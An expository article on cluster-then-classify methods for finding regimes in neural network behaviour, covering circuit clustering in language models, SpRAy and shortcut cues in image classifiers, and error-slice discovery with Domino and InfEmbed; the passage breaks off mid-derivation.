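# Cluster-then-classify methods for finding regimes in model behaviour and failures

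## How grouping inputs and then classifying them can reveal regimes

Cluster-then-classify methods test whether a trained neural network handles different inputs in different ways. First, an unsupervised algorithm, which needs no labels, sorts the network's inputs, internal states or errors into groups. A researcher then fits a simple model within each group, or compares the groups, to see whether the network behaves differently in each. Researchers have applied these methods to image classifiers and language models.

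Grouping inputs is useful because an average over all of them may not describe any one of them. For example, a network might score loan applications by income when the applicant has a salary and by bank balance when the applicant is self-employed. An analysis of all applications together will show that income and balance both matter somewhat, even though each applicant's score depends on only one of them.

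### Mechanism, regime and cluster

A mechanism is the internal computation that carries a model from an input to its output. A regime is a set of inputs for which one mechanism mainly determines the output. Both exist in the model whether or not anyone has found them. A cluster is a group of data points that an unsupervised algorithm returns, so it depends on the algorithm and the numbers it was given. In the loan example, the salaried applicants form a regime. A clustering algorithm might group them together, but it might equally group applicants from large cities, whom the network processes like everyone else. We can't tell from the clustering alone which has happened.

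In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) say that a mechanistic explanation must concern the model itself, refer to real entities inside it, make testable predictions, and trace a step-by-step causal chain. By this standard, they find that clustering inputs or activations compresses the input space and can be tested by checking how well a typical member of a cluster predicts the model's behaviour on the rest, but that it offers no causal chain. They assess clustering alone, and the classification step that follows it is meant to supply some of what is missing.

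Visible differences between inputs are also a poor guide to regimes. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compared two styles of prompting a language model to do the same task. It examined attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, and in particular a type it calls lexical task heads. On average, 73% of a task's lexical task heads appeared under both styles, and these heads produced the same outputs for different prompts of one task. Unrelated tasks often used a different set. So two prompts can look very different and still run largely through the same parts of the model, though the count of shared heads does not show whether the other 27% change the computation.

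### Probes, attribution and circuits

To find the mechanism behind a cluster, a researcher needs a way to look inside the model. The simplest is the linear probe. While a network processes an input, its units take on numerical values called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and predicts "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. The researcher fits the weights on examples for which the answer is known, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract, although the model may not use it.

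Ablation tests whether a model uses a component. The researcher switches the component off, for instance by setting its activation to zero or to its average value, and observes how the output changes. An attribution is a score for how much an input feature or internal component contributed to an output. Ablating every component in turn gives these scores directly but is slow, so many methods approximate the effect from the model's gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in an input or activation.

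Researchers use attribution scores to find circuits. They treat the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and other components, and whose edges are the connections between them. A circuit is a subset of this graph that reproduces the model's behaviour on some inputs when the rest is ablated. Researchers usually score every edge on every example, average the scores over the dataset, and keep the highest-ranked edges until the circuit reproduces enough of the behaviour. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives the common definition that a circuit is sufficient to produce a target behaviour. This requirement is weaker than it sounds, because a circuit that contains the parts for two regimes is sufficient for both.

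Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, studied two tasks that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct handles by different mechanisms. One was addition ("10 + 50 ="). The other was entity binding, in which a prompt lists the contents of several boxes and the model must name what one of them holds. They extracted a circuit for each task and measured its faithfulness on a scale where 1 matches the full model and 0 is no better than ablating the whole circuit. The addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding, while the binding circuit scored 0.60 on binding and 0.12 on addition. They then extracted one circuit of the same size, 5% of the model's edges, from an equal mix of the two datasets. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on binding.

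The mixed circuit's edges reveal two mechanisms that can't be seen in those last two numbers. Of these edges, 28% occurred in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the binding circuit, and 2% in neither. The averaging step had combined two computations. The experimenters knew how the inputs divided because they had mixed the two tasks themselves, but a cluster-then-classify method has to find the division without being given it.

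### The procedure

A researcher first chooses a representation, the list of numbers that stands for each input. It might hold raw input features, one layer's activations, or attribution scores. Rai and colleagues use one attribution score per edge, or about ten thousand numbers per prompt for the small model GPT-2 and about a million for Llama-3.1-8B. For each prompt, they mark the smallest set of edges that holds 99% of the total score and discard the sizes of the scores. They then compress each list to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the data vary most, though these may not be the directions that affect the model's output.

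The next step is to choose a distance, a rule for how far apart two such lists are. Ordinary straight-line distance treats all numbers alike, so a feature that runs into the thousands outweighs one that runs from 0 to 1. Cosine distance compares the directions of two lists, treated as vectors, and ignores their magnitudes. The distance determines which inputs count as similar, even when it is left at the software's default.

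Then the clustering itself. The most widely used algorithm is k-means, which divides the data into $k$ groups around $k$ centres. It assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. The aim is to make the total squared distance from points to their centres as small as possible:

$$\mathrm{SSE}=\sum_{x}\min_{j}\lVert x-c_j\rVert^2$$

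where $x$ runs over the data points and $c_j$ over the centres. The procedure usually stops at a solution that small moves cannot improve, which may not be the best one, so different starting centres can give different clusters. Schubert (2022), in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*, adds a warning that matters here. The algorithm always returns exactly $k$ clusters, whether or not the data contain any, which gives a "(false) suggestion of success". It also implicitly assumes round clusters of similar size, and goes wrong when the axes have very different scales.

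Other clustering algorithms make different assumptions. Spectral clustering cuts a graph of neighbouring points into pieces. Average-linkage clustering repeatedly merges the two groups whose members are closest on average, producing a tree. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) applied average-linkage clustering to prompts in several languages, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". It clustered the prompts using traces of the components each one used and the signals that passed between those components. The prompts grouped first by sentence template, regardless of language, and then by language within each template. The tree shows both levels, whereas k-means with a single value of $k$ would have shown only one.

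After grouping the inputs, the researcher fits a classifier, probe or circuit in each group, or compares them across groups, and checks the result on data not used in any earlier step. Rai and colleagues split each dataset 60/20/20 into examples for discovery, validation and testing. They describe their clusters as hypotheses about mechanisms, which seems right at this stage.

### How many clusters?

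The analyst has to choose $k$, and cannot do so just by minimizing the total squared distance. A larger $k$ always permits a smaller total, down to zero when every point is its own cluster.

One common aid is the silhouette. For each point, let $d_{\text{own}}$ be its average distance to the other members of its cluster and $d_{\text{next}}$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The point's silhouette is

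$$\frac{d_{\text{next}}-d_{\text{own}}}{\max(d_{\text{own}},\,d_{\text{next}})}$$

which is close to 1 for a point deep inside a well-separated cluster, near 0 on a border, and negative for a point that sits closer to another cluster. The researcher tries several values of $k$ and takes the one with the highest average. Because the formula needs a nearest other cluster, it can never recommend $k=1$, the answer "there are no groups here".

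Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, proposed the gap statistic, which can. It compares the scatter left within clusters with the scatter that the same algorithm leaves on simulated data without any clusters:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(k)=E[\log \mathrm{SSE}'_k]-\log \mathrm{SSE}_k$$

Here $\mathrm{SSE}'_k$ comes from the simulated data. R Documentation's *Gap Statistic for Estimating the Number of Clusters* describes an R implementation that draws these data uniformly from a box spanning the range of the real data. The original rule picks the smallest $k$ for which $\mathrm{Gap}(k)\ge \mathrm{Gap}(k+1)-s_{k+1}$, where $s_{k+1}$ is the simulation's standard error. This is the first $k$ at which adding another cluster brings no clear improvement over what noise would give.

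The silhouette and the gap statistic both fail on simple cases. Schubert tried them on artificial data with known structure. On three well-separated groups, both returned three clusters. On a single bell-shaped cloud, the gap statistic correctly returned one cluster, but the silhouette returned three. On evenly spread points, both found clusters that were not there, with the silhouette returning four. On 25 small blobs, some of them touching, the silhouette returned 21. When Rai and colleagues clustered real prompts for variants of a single task, the gap statistic split the data too finely. They instead set $k$ to the number of variants they had put in, which a researcher without labels would not know.

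These failures arise because the silhouette score and the gap statistic measure only how the points are arranged in space, not what the model does with the inputs.

### A worked example

Suppose a model takes three binary features, $r$, $a$ and $b$. It looks up $r$, then copies $a$ if $r=0$ and $b$ if $r=1$, so it has two regimes of four inputs each. A researcher who sees only the inputs and answers tries to imitate the model with a single linear classifier, which answers 1 when a weighted sum exceeds zero. One of the best is $3a+2b-r-2.5>0$.

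| $r$ | $a$ | $b$ | Model's answer | Weighted sum | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1.5 | 0 (wrong) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

It gets seven of eight right, and no choice of weights gets all eight. The model answers 1 on the inputs $(r,a,b)=(0,1,0)$ and $(1,0,1)$, and 0 on $(0,0,1)$ and $(1,1,0)$. Each pair adds up, feature by feature, to $(1,1,1)$, so for any classifier with weights $w_r, w_a, w_b$ and constant $c$, the two weighted sums in each pair total $w_r+w_a+w_b+2c$. A perfect classifier would need this total to be positive for the first pair and zero or less for the second, but it is the same for both.

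If all eight inputs are equally likely, the single classifier is right 87.5% of the time. Its errors all fall on one kind of input, so they are not noise, though they could easily be mistaken for it at that accuracy. If we divide the inputs by $r$, $a-0.5>0$ is right on all four inputs with $r=0$, and $b-0.5>0$ is right on all four with $r=1$.

If we add a fourth feature $t$, which is either 0 or 100, varies independently of the others and has no effect on the answer, there are sixteen inputs. K-means on the raw features with $k=2$ splits them by $t$, because that leaves a total squared distance of 12, compared with 40,008 for a split by $r$ and 40,012 for no split. The clusters are well separated, with an average silhouette of 0.99, and the gap statistic also favours two clusters. But each cluster contains all eight combinations of $r$, $a$ and $b$, four from each regime, so the clustering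 has not separated the regimes. Since $t$ is constant within a cluster, it cannot help a classifier there, and the proof above still applies. The best linear classifier gets seven of eight inputs right in each cluster, as before.

Rescaling $t$ to run from 0 to 1 like the other features only partly fixes the problem. No feature dominates the distances any more, so k-means does equally well by splitting on $r$, $a$, $b$ or $t$, and the starting centres determine which split it returns.

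Changing the representation works better. For each input, we flip each feature in turn and record a crude attribution score, which is 1 if the model's answer changes and 0 if it does not. When $r=0$, flipping $a$ always changes the answer and flipping $b$ never does; when $r=1$, the reverse is true. Flipping $r$ matters only where $a$ and $b$ differ, and flipping $t$ never matters, however large its values. k-means on these lists of scores finds the regimes because a split by $r$ leaves a total squared distance of 4 from the cluster centres, while a split by whether $a$ equals $b$ leaves 8. This is easy in the toy model because its attribution scores are exact. In a large network they are approximations, and Rai and colleagues acknowledge that their clusters depend on how well the scores reflect the mechanism.

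### Separate and comparative classification

Researchers use the classification step in two ways. In separate classification, they train a local classifier on each cluster alone and check whether these do better than a single classifier trained on all the inputs. In comparative classification, they study how the clusters differ. They might run a transfer test, which applies one group's classifier or circuit to another group's inputs, or train a classifier to predict which group an input belongs to and look at the features it relies on.

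Classifying each group separately can succeed by chance when the groups are small. There are 35 ways to divide the eight inputs in the table into two groups of four, and in 34 of them a linear classifier can perfectly separate the answers within each group. With a thousand inputs, a random half will contain all eight combinations, and the best linear classifier for that half will again get only about seven in eight right. To check for chance improvements, careful studies include a random-partition baseline, which repeats the analysis on an equal number of groups formed at random. An improvement that also appears with random groups is not evidence of regimes.

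Comparative classification reveals the failure with $t$. The classifier from the $t=0$ cluster also gets seven of eight right in the $t=100$ cluster, so the model answers the same way in both. A classifier trained to predict cluster membership shows that $t$ predicts the cluster perfectly, while $r$, $a$ and $b$ do no better than chance. When the inputs are grouped by $r$ instead, the rule "answer $a$" is right on every input where $r=0$ but on only two of the four where $r=1$, so the model answers differently in the two groups.

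Groups can fail the transfer test without being regimes. Suppose we divide the eight inputs by $a$ instead of $r$. Where $a=0$, the model answers 1 only if $r$ and $b$ are both 1. Where $a=1$, it answers 0 only if $r=1$ and $b=0$. A linear classifier fits each of these rules perfectly, and each rule gets two of four right in the other group, the same scores as for the split by $r$. Local fit and transfer therefore give no reason to prefer $r$ to $a$ as the boundary between regimes. The flip scores do give a reason, because they vary less within the groups defined by $r$, but they too describe only how answers respond to inputs. In the example, $r$ marks the boundary by stipulation. With a real network, the researcher has to search inside the model for the lookup, for instance with an interchange intervention, which involves replacing an internal value computed on one input with the value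 computed on another and recording what happens to the output.

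## Grouping explanation maps of image classifiers

Researchers clustered attribution scores, like the flip scores in the toy example, for image classifiers years before Rai and colleagues clustered circuit edges in language models. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) proposed an early method, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. It is meant to show how a classifier makes decisions across a whole dataset.

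An image classifier can give right answers for a bad reason, like Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language. A test set will not expose this if its images contain the same misleading cue. By 2019, several methods could make a heatmap of the pixels that contributed to one decision, but someone still had to look through the heatmaps one at a time. SpRAy sorts the heatmaps so that a person needs to look at only a few groups.

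### The four steps

The first step computes a heatmap for every image by layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from the classifier's score for a class, say "horse", and divides it among the units of the layer below in proportion to what each contributed. It repeats this, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. If unit $i$ contributed $z_{ij}$ to unit $j$ in the layer above, and unit $j$ has relevance $R_j$, then unit $i$ receives

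$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

For example, a unit with relevance 6, whose two inputs contributed 2 and 1, passes 4 to the first and 2 to the second. Each step preserves the total relevance, so the relevances of all the pixels add up to the score.

The second step makes the maps the same size. Lapuschkin and colleagues laid a 20×20 grid over each map and added up the relevance in each cell, which leaves 400 numbers per image. Grids of 5×5, 10×10 and 50×50 gave qualitatively similar results.

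The third step is spectral clustering. It links each map to its $k$ nearest neighbours, where Lapuschkin and colleagues set $k$ to the logarithm of the number of maps. The affinity matrix $W$ records the links: $w_{ij}=1$ if either map is among the other's nearest neighbours, and 0 if not. A diagonal matrix $D$ holds the number of links each map has, and the graph Laplacian is

$$L=D-W$$

To see what this matrix is for, give each map $i$ a number $v_i$. Then

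$$v^\top L v=\sum_{\text{linked pairs}}(v_i-v_j)^2$$

The sum is small when linked maps have similar numbers. If the maps form two groups with no links between them, giving one number to every map in the first group and another to every map in the second makes the sum zero. The eigenvectors of $L$ are the unit-length assignments that minimise this sum, each at right angles to the ones before it, and the eigenvalues are the sums they achieve. The number of zero eigenvalues is therefore the number of unconnected groups. Each map's entries in the first few eigenvectors become its new coordinates, and an ordinary clustering algorithm such as k-means groups the maps by these coordinates.

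In real data the groups usually have a few links between them, so only the first eigenvalue is exactly zero. The fourth step is to look for several eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump, called an eigengap. Six maps are enough to show it:

| Links among the six maps | Eigenvalues of $L$ | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Two triangles, no link between them | 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3 | after the second |
| Two triangles joined by one link | 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3, 4.56 | after the second |
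| Every map linked to every other | 0, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | after the first |

A gap after the second eigenvalue suggests two groups, and a gap after the first suggests only one. The gap becomes less clear as the groups overlap more. In an artificial example with four bell-shaped groups, Lapuschkin and colleagues found a clear gap after the fourth eigenvalue when the groups overlapped slightly, but no distinct gap when they overlapped a lot. For their image data they used a normalised version of $L$, which makes the eigenvalues comparable between classes with different numbers of images.

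Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, note that the original paper gives no explicit reason for choosing spectral clustering over a simpler method. They guess that it was chosen because it can handle irregularly shaped groups, which k-means applied directly to the maps cannot.

### Horses and source tags

SpRAy clusters explanation maps rather than the photographs themselves because a classifier may give two similar photographs the same label for different reasons. It might recognise a horse in one photograph by the animal and in another from the same field by something in the corner of the frame. Clustering the photographs would put these two in the same group.

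Lapuschkin and colleagues found a case of this kind in PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 types of object. They fine-tuned a deep neural network that had already been trained on a larger dataset, and compared it with a Fisher vector classifier. This older design collects statistics about small patches of the image and applies a linear rule to them. The two classifiers scored almost the same on horses, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

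The largest gap between eigenvalues came after the first for both the horse photographs and the network's maps, which suggests a single group in each. The Fisher vector classifier's maps had gaps after the third and fourth eigenvalues. Lapuschkin and colleagues describe four clusters in these maps. The relevance lay on the horse and rider in one cluster, on the wooden hurdles of show-jumping events in another, and on a source tag, a line of copyright text near the bottom of the picture, in the other two. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, which nobody had noticed when the benchmark was set up. Clustering the photographs had only sorted them by the colour and layout of the scene.

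A heatmap that highlights the tag doesn't prove that the classifier relies on it, so the researchers tested this by editing pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer detected a horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier detected a horse there. Across the test set, it recognised a much larger share of the horses in pictures with a tag than in pictures without one. These results are good evidence that the classifier relies on the tag, but weaker evidence that SpRAy can discover such problems, because the researchers had already found the tag by looking through heatmaps by hand.

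The evidence that the Fisher vector classifier uses hurdles is weaker. Both classifiers recognised horses more reliably in pictures with hurdles, but horses photographed head-on in mid-jump also look tall and narrow, and the network's maps highlighted the horse and the rider's knees, not the hurdle. The recognition rates cannot separate the effect of the hurdle from that of the pose, so the claim rests mostly on the Fisher vector classifier's maps.

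Different clusters can also come from the same mechanism. One of the two tag clusters holds upright pictures and the other holds wide ones. As far as anyone can tell, the classifier does the same thing in both, and the maps differ because the tag takes up a different part of the grid. When Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to a network playing the video game Video Pinball, two of the three main clusters came from a single manoeuvre, in which the network kept moving the ball up and down through the same target. The ball was high in one cluster and low in the other. Because the maps are laid out by position, clustering them can split a regime when the feature the model relies on moves.

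### A discovery about aeroplanes

SpRAy found a pattern in the neural network's explanation maps that manual inspection of maps from all 20 classes had missed. In a small cluster of aeroplane maps, the relevance was on bands at the edges of the image. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded each photograph by repeating its edge pixels, which often produces plain blue bands around an aeroplane in flight.

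To test this, the researchers cropped the same photographs, mirrored the picture into the strips, or filled the strips with sky blue, a random colour or random noise. All of these changes lowered the average aeroplane score of the aeroplane photographs. Noise lowered it the most, and sky blue lowered it less than cropping or a random colour did. On photographs of other things, plain strips of a suitable colour raised the aeroplane score. The effect was larger with strips above and below the picture than with strips at its sides, which is consistent with the network having learned to associate sky in those positions with aeroplanes.

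Across the class, however, most of the relevance fell on the aeroplanes themselves, and Lapuschkin and colleagues conclude that the network does not mainly depend on the border to recognise them. A cue that only adds to the score on many images is not enough to make a regime, but the cluster still revealed a real flaw in the network.

### Ranking the classes of a large dataset

A person can inspect every set of eigenvalues when there are 20 classes, but ImageNet, which many image networks are trained on, has a thousand. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) automated the choice of which classes to inspect. For each class, the method clusters the maps several times in the eigenvector coordinates and measures how well the clusters separate.

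The measure comes from Fisher discriminant analysis. If $\mu_k$ is the centre of cluster $k$ and $\mu$ the centre of all the points, the scatter within clusters and the scatter between them are

$$S_w=\sum_k\sum_{x\in k}(x-\mu_k)(x-\mu_k)^\top,\qquad S_b=\sum_k(\mu_k-\mu)(\mu_k-\mu)^\top$$

The analysis finds the directions along which the clusters are tight and far apart, meaning that $S_b$ is large compared with $S_w$. This gives each clustering a separability score, and a class's score $\tau$ is the average over all its clusterings. The classes with the highest $\tau$ are the first candidates for inspection.

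An analyst cannot tell from a high $\tau$ what separates the clusters. A class that covers two very different-looking kinds of object could also score high, even if nothing is wrong. Anders and colleagues accept that calling a feature an artifact often depends on domain knowledge and on what one expects the model to do.

Once an analyst has recognised an artifact in a cluster, the cluster supplies examples for the classification step. Anders and colleagues train a linear classifier, in effect a probe, to tell activations of images with the artifact from activations of images without it. Its weights, scaled to length one, give a direction $v$ that stands for the artifact inside the network. They then correct the network in one of two ways. The first adds the artifact to examples from other classes and continues training, so that the artifact no longer predicts the class. The second leaves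 the weights alone and inserts a layer that replaces each activation vector $x$ with

$$h(x)=(I-vv^\top)x+vv^\top z$$

where $z$ is the average activation of the clean images. This gives every image the same component along $v$ and leaves the rest of the vector as it was. It works only if the network keeps everything else it needs in directions at right angles to $v$, which the researchers call a strong assumption.

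They applied these methods to ImageNet, to a benchmark of faces and to a collection of skin-lesion images, and report that the corrections significantly reduced the networks' reliance on artifacts. The corrections are also a better test of what a network uses than the maps are. If fixing the component along $v$ changes the network's decisions, then the network was using something that lies along $v$.

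### The 2026 reproducibility study

Delzer and Bender tested five methods for correcting classifiers that rely on a misleading cue, or confounder. Four of them need to know which images contain the confounder:

- Deep Feature Reweighting retrains the last layer on a balanced set of images.
- Group DRO trains with extra weight on the groups where the model does worst.
- P-ClArC is the inserted layer that Anders and colleagues proposed.
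- RR-ClArC retrains the model with a penalty for sensitivity to the direction $v$.

The fifth, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, does not use such labels. It generates altered images that flip the model's answer and asks a teacher whether each answer should have flipped. If the teacher says no, the method adds the image to the training data.

Such labels rarely exist in practice, so Delzer and Bender ran the first four methods twice, once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy. They used five datasets, four in two versions with different distributions of the confounder. Each of these eight versions had only 1,000 images for training and validation, and its smallest groups had ten images. The last column of the table gives the lowest and highest share of images with the correct label for the groups that SpRAy found.

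| Dataset | Task | Confounder | Versions with usable SpRAy labels | Correct labels per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares (synthetic) | Bright or dark square | Background brightness | 2 of 2 | 82–100% |
| CelebA Smiling | Smiling or not | Opacity of a watermark | 1 of 2 | 20–99% |
| CelebA Blond | Blond or not | Gender | 0 of 2 | none |
| Camelyon17 | Cancer in a tissue sample | Colour cast from the hospital | 1 of 2 | 65–100% |
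| Follicles | Growth stage of an ovarian follicle | Size | 1 of 1 | 63–97% |

SpRAy did well only on the synthetic squares. In the smiling data, it put 30 images into a group that should have had ten, and only a fifth of the 30 had the right label. That is a poor result for a method known for finding cues like watermarks. But the task was harder than the original one, in which a horse photograph either had a source tag or did not. Here every photograph had a watermark, more opaque in some than in others. Ten images is also a small number for a cluster.

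Even these labels took a lot of human help. K-means and three other algorithms almost never produced usable groups from the spectral coordinates. Delzer and Bender instead plotted the coordinates in two dimensions and drew the clusters by hand, after trying many settings. They knew which confounder they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't would have found the same groups.

Poor labels made the corrections worse. On the follicles, RR-ClArC raised accuracy, averaged over the four groups, from 72.5% to 79.8% with the true labels, but lowered it to 68.8% with SpRAy's labels. Label quality doesn't explain every such difference. On one version of the squares, SpRAy's labels were nearly perfect, yet the same method scored seven points higher with them than with the true labels. The choice of the final model was partly luck, because the validation sets had only two images from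 each of the smallest groups. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation had the highest average in six of the nine cases, but its teacher was a model trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert.

Some of SpRAy's misses were groups based on features other than hospital or gender. In the tissue samples it picked out images with a black bar across them, and in the blond data it often grouped people by background colour. These groups were useless for the study, which had true labels only for hospital and gender. The models may still have relied on the bar or the background, but Delzer and Bender did not test this.

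The successes also need careful interpretation. In one version of the squares, the model's answers on new images depended almost entirely on the background. It was nearly always right when the background indicated the correct answer and nearly always wrong otherwise. SpRAy's clusters of bright and dark backgrounds may therefore reflect two values of one feature, which the model handles in one way. However, the model had memorised the few exceptions in its training set and may have processed those differently. Either way, the accuracy of the labels measures how well the clusters match the confounder, which is a property of the images.

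### Brain scans

Medical researchers still cluster relevance maps. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) studied networks that distinguish brain scans of Alzheimer's patients from those of healthy people. They asked whether skull-stripping, a routine step that removes everything but the brain from the image, gives the network an unintended cue. They used 990 scans from 159 patients and 990 from 201 controls matched by age and sex, and kept all of each person's scans together when splitting the data.

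Tinauer and colleagues trained the same small network on eight versions of the brain scans, with and without the skull, and with grey values either intact or reduced to black and white at one of three thresholds. With grey values intact, accuracy was 71.1% on whole scans and 81.6% on skull-stripped ones. Reducing the skull-stripped scans to black and white removed most of the brain tissue's texture, yet accuracy stayed between 78.1% and 81.6%. The relevance maps mostly highlighted the outline of the brain that skull-stripping creates. They also used spectral clustering to compare the maps and study the scans that the networks misclassified, but their main evidence comes from the retraining.

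The argument is reasonable but has one gap. A network trained on black-and-white scans has to use shape, and its accuracy shows that shape is enough, but the network trained on the grey scans could have used texture and done equally well. The maps are some evidence against this, because the two kinds of network produce fairly similar ones (correlations between 0.51 and 0.58). One can also question the word "shortcut", since Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain and some of that shrinkage will show in its outline.

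### What the maps have to get right

All of these results depend on the attribution method. A cluster of maps is a regime only if the maps reflect the computation that produced the outputs. Relevances can add up to the score without reflecting that computation. For example, dividing the score equally among all the pixels would meet this condition but provide no information about the model.

Different explanation methods can give different accounts of the same network. Lapuschkin and colleagues followed networks as they learned the video game Breakout, in which a good player digs a tunnel through the side of a brick wall. As training went on, relevance propagation assigned increasing relevance to the tunnel. Gradient maps gave the tunnel no weight at any stage, so someone who clustered them could have missed the change of strategy. The researchers could see the tunnel by watching the game,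 but there may be no such check for an unfamiliar behaviour. Nor is it enough that a map looks sensible. Delzer and Bender found that clear, readable heatmaps of faces often led to useless clusters, while cruder maps of the squares led to good ones.

Anders and colleagues point out that a model can be altered so that its attribution maps show almost anything while its predictions stay the same. Clusters of such maps would be worthless. Cutting the source tag out of a photograph and rerunning the classifier would still show whether it relies on the tag, because this test doesn't use attribution maps.

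## Grouping a model's errors

A researcher with labelled data can identify a model's errors without an attribution method, then group them and look for what the members of each group share. Such a group may show where the model fails, or it may help explain why. For example, "This classifier misses collapsed lungs in X-rays without a chest drain" describes a failure. An explanation would add that the classifier relies on the drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, so it misses patients not yet treated.

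A slice is a subset of the data on which a model has a higher error rate than it does overall, but it need not be a regime. If the classifier bases every X-ray prediction on whether a drain is present, the same mechanism produces its correct answers and its errors. Two regimes can also have the same error rate, in which case sorting by error will not separate them.

### Domino

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) formally defines slice discovery. A slice discovery method takes a trained classifier and a labelled dataset, and returns groups of examples. It succeeds if, for every real slice, it returns a group whose members mostly belong to that slice. A real slice must be one that a specialist would recognise, such as "patients without chest drains".

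Ordinary clustering is not designed to find errors. A classifier's loss is a number that is large when the classifier is badly wrong. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that adding the loss to the numbers that represent each image before clustering often fails, probably because those numbers outweigh it. In the toy example with $t$, a single feature outweighed all the others.

Their own method, Domino, takes its representation from CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts to place each image near text that describes it. It then fits a mixture model, which treats every image as a draw from one of several hidden slices. Each slice $S_j$ has a bell-shaped distribution of embeddings $z$, a distribution of true labels $y$ and a distribution of the classifier's predictions $\hat y$. The fit maximises

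$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,P(y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

The weight $\gamma$ sets how much labels and predictions count relative to the embedding. Suppose a photograph shows a bird that the classifier missed, and its embedding is four times as likely under slice A as under slice B. The slices are equally common and contain birds equally often, but the classifier predicts "no bird" on 90% of the images in B and only 10% of those in A. With $\gamma=0$, the photograph has an 80% probability of belonging to A. With $\gamma=1$, the wrong prediction also counts, and because it is nine times as likely under B, the probability of A drops to 31%. With $\gamma=10$, that factor of nine becomes $9^{10}$, about 3.5 billion, and the photograph almost certainly belongs to B.

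A small $\gamma$ therefore gives groups of similar images that may contain few errors, and a large $\gamma$ gives groups of errors that may have little else in common. Eyuboglu and colleagues set it to 10, which is less extreme than it looks because their embeddings have up to 256 numbers and can favour one slice by a factor far larger than four.

Domino fits 25 slices and returns those in which the predictions differ most from the true labels. The measure compares only the overall frequencies of predicted and true labels, so a slice with as many missed birds as false positives would score zero even if every answer in it were wrong. To avoid such mixtures, Domino starts the fit from clusters that each contain almost only one type of outcome, such as missed birds.

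Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 cases with a planted slice to test Domino, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They planted slices by making one kind of example rare in the training data, by correlating the label with a misleading cue, or by mislabelling one kind of example. Domino identified 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. In some of the misses, Domino may have found a real weakness in the classifier that nobody planted, which the test doesn't count.

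On photographs, a simple baseline that sorts examples by true label and prediction was better than Domino's mixture model at finding slices where a cue misleads the classifier. This makes sense, because a classifier that relies heavily on a cue will make most of its errors on examples where the cue misleads, so no further clustering is needed to find them. But Domino was much better than the alternatives on rare and mislabelled slices, where the errors are harder to isolate.

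Domino describes errors without explaining them, returning the same kind of group whether the cause was rarity, a misleading cue or bad labels. It also doesn't use the classifier's internal activations, since its embeddings come from another network. In some of the tests, Eyuboglu and colleagues simulated a classifier by drawing its predictions at random, with more errors inside the slice than outside, so there was no mechanism to find. On natural images with real classifiers, CLIP's embeddings led to better slices than the classifier's own activations did, by nearly 15 points of precision. The gap was much smaller for errors caused by misleading cues, probably because a classifier that relies on a cue has to represent it.

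### Errors traced to the same training examples

InfEmbed, a method that Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, proposed, tries to group errors by cause. Its slices should contain predictions that are "wrong for the same reason", and Wang and colleagues look for that reason in the training data. They use influence functions, which estimate how much the loss on a test example $z$ would change if one removed a training example $z'$ and retrained the model:

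$$I(z',z)=\nabla L(z')^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

Here $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights, and $H$ is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. InfEmbed treats two test examples as wrong for the same reason if the same training examples influence them in the same way. A full list of influences would have one number per training example, so InfEmbed instead represents each example as a vector of about 100 numbers, chosen so that the dot product of a training example's vector and a test example's vector approximates the influence. It then runs k-means on the test examples' vectors.

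A simplified case shows why this brings errors together. If only the weights of the last layer count and one ignores $H$, the similarity of two examples is

$$(y-p)^\top(y'-p')\;\times\;x^\top x'$$

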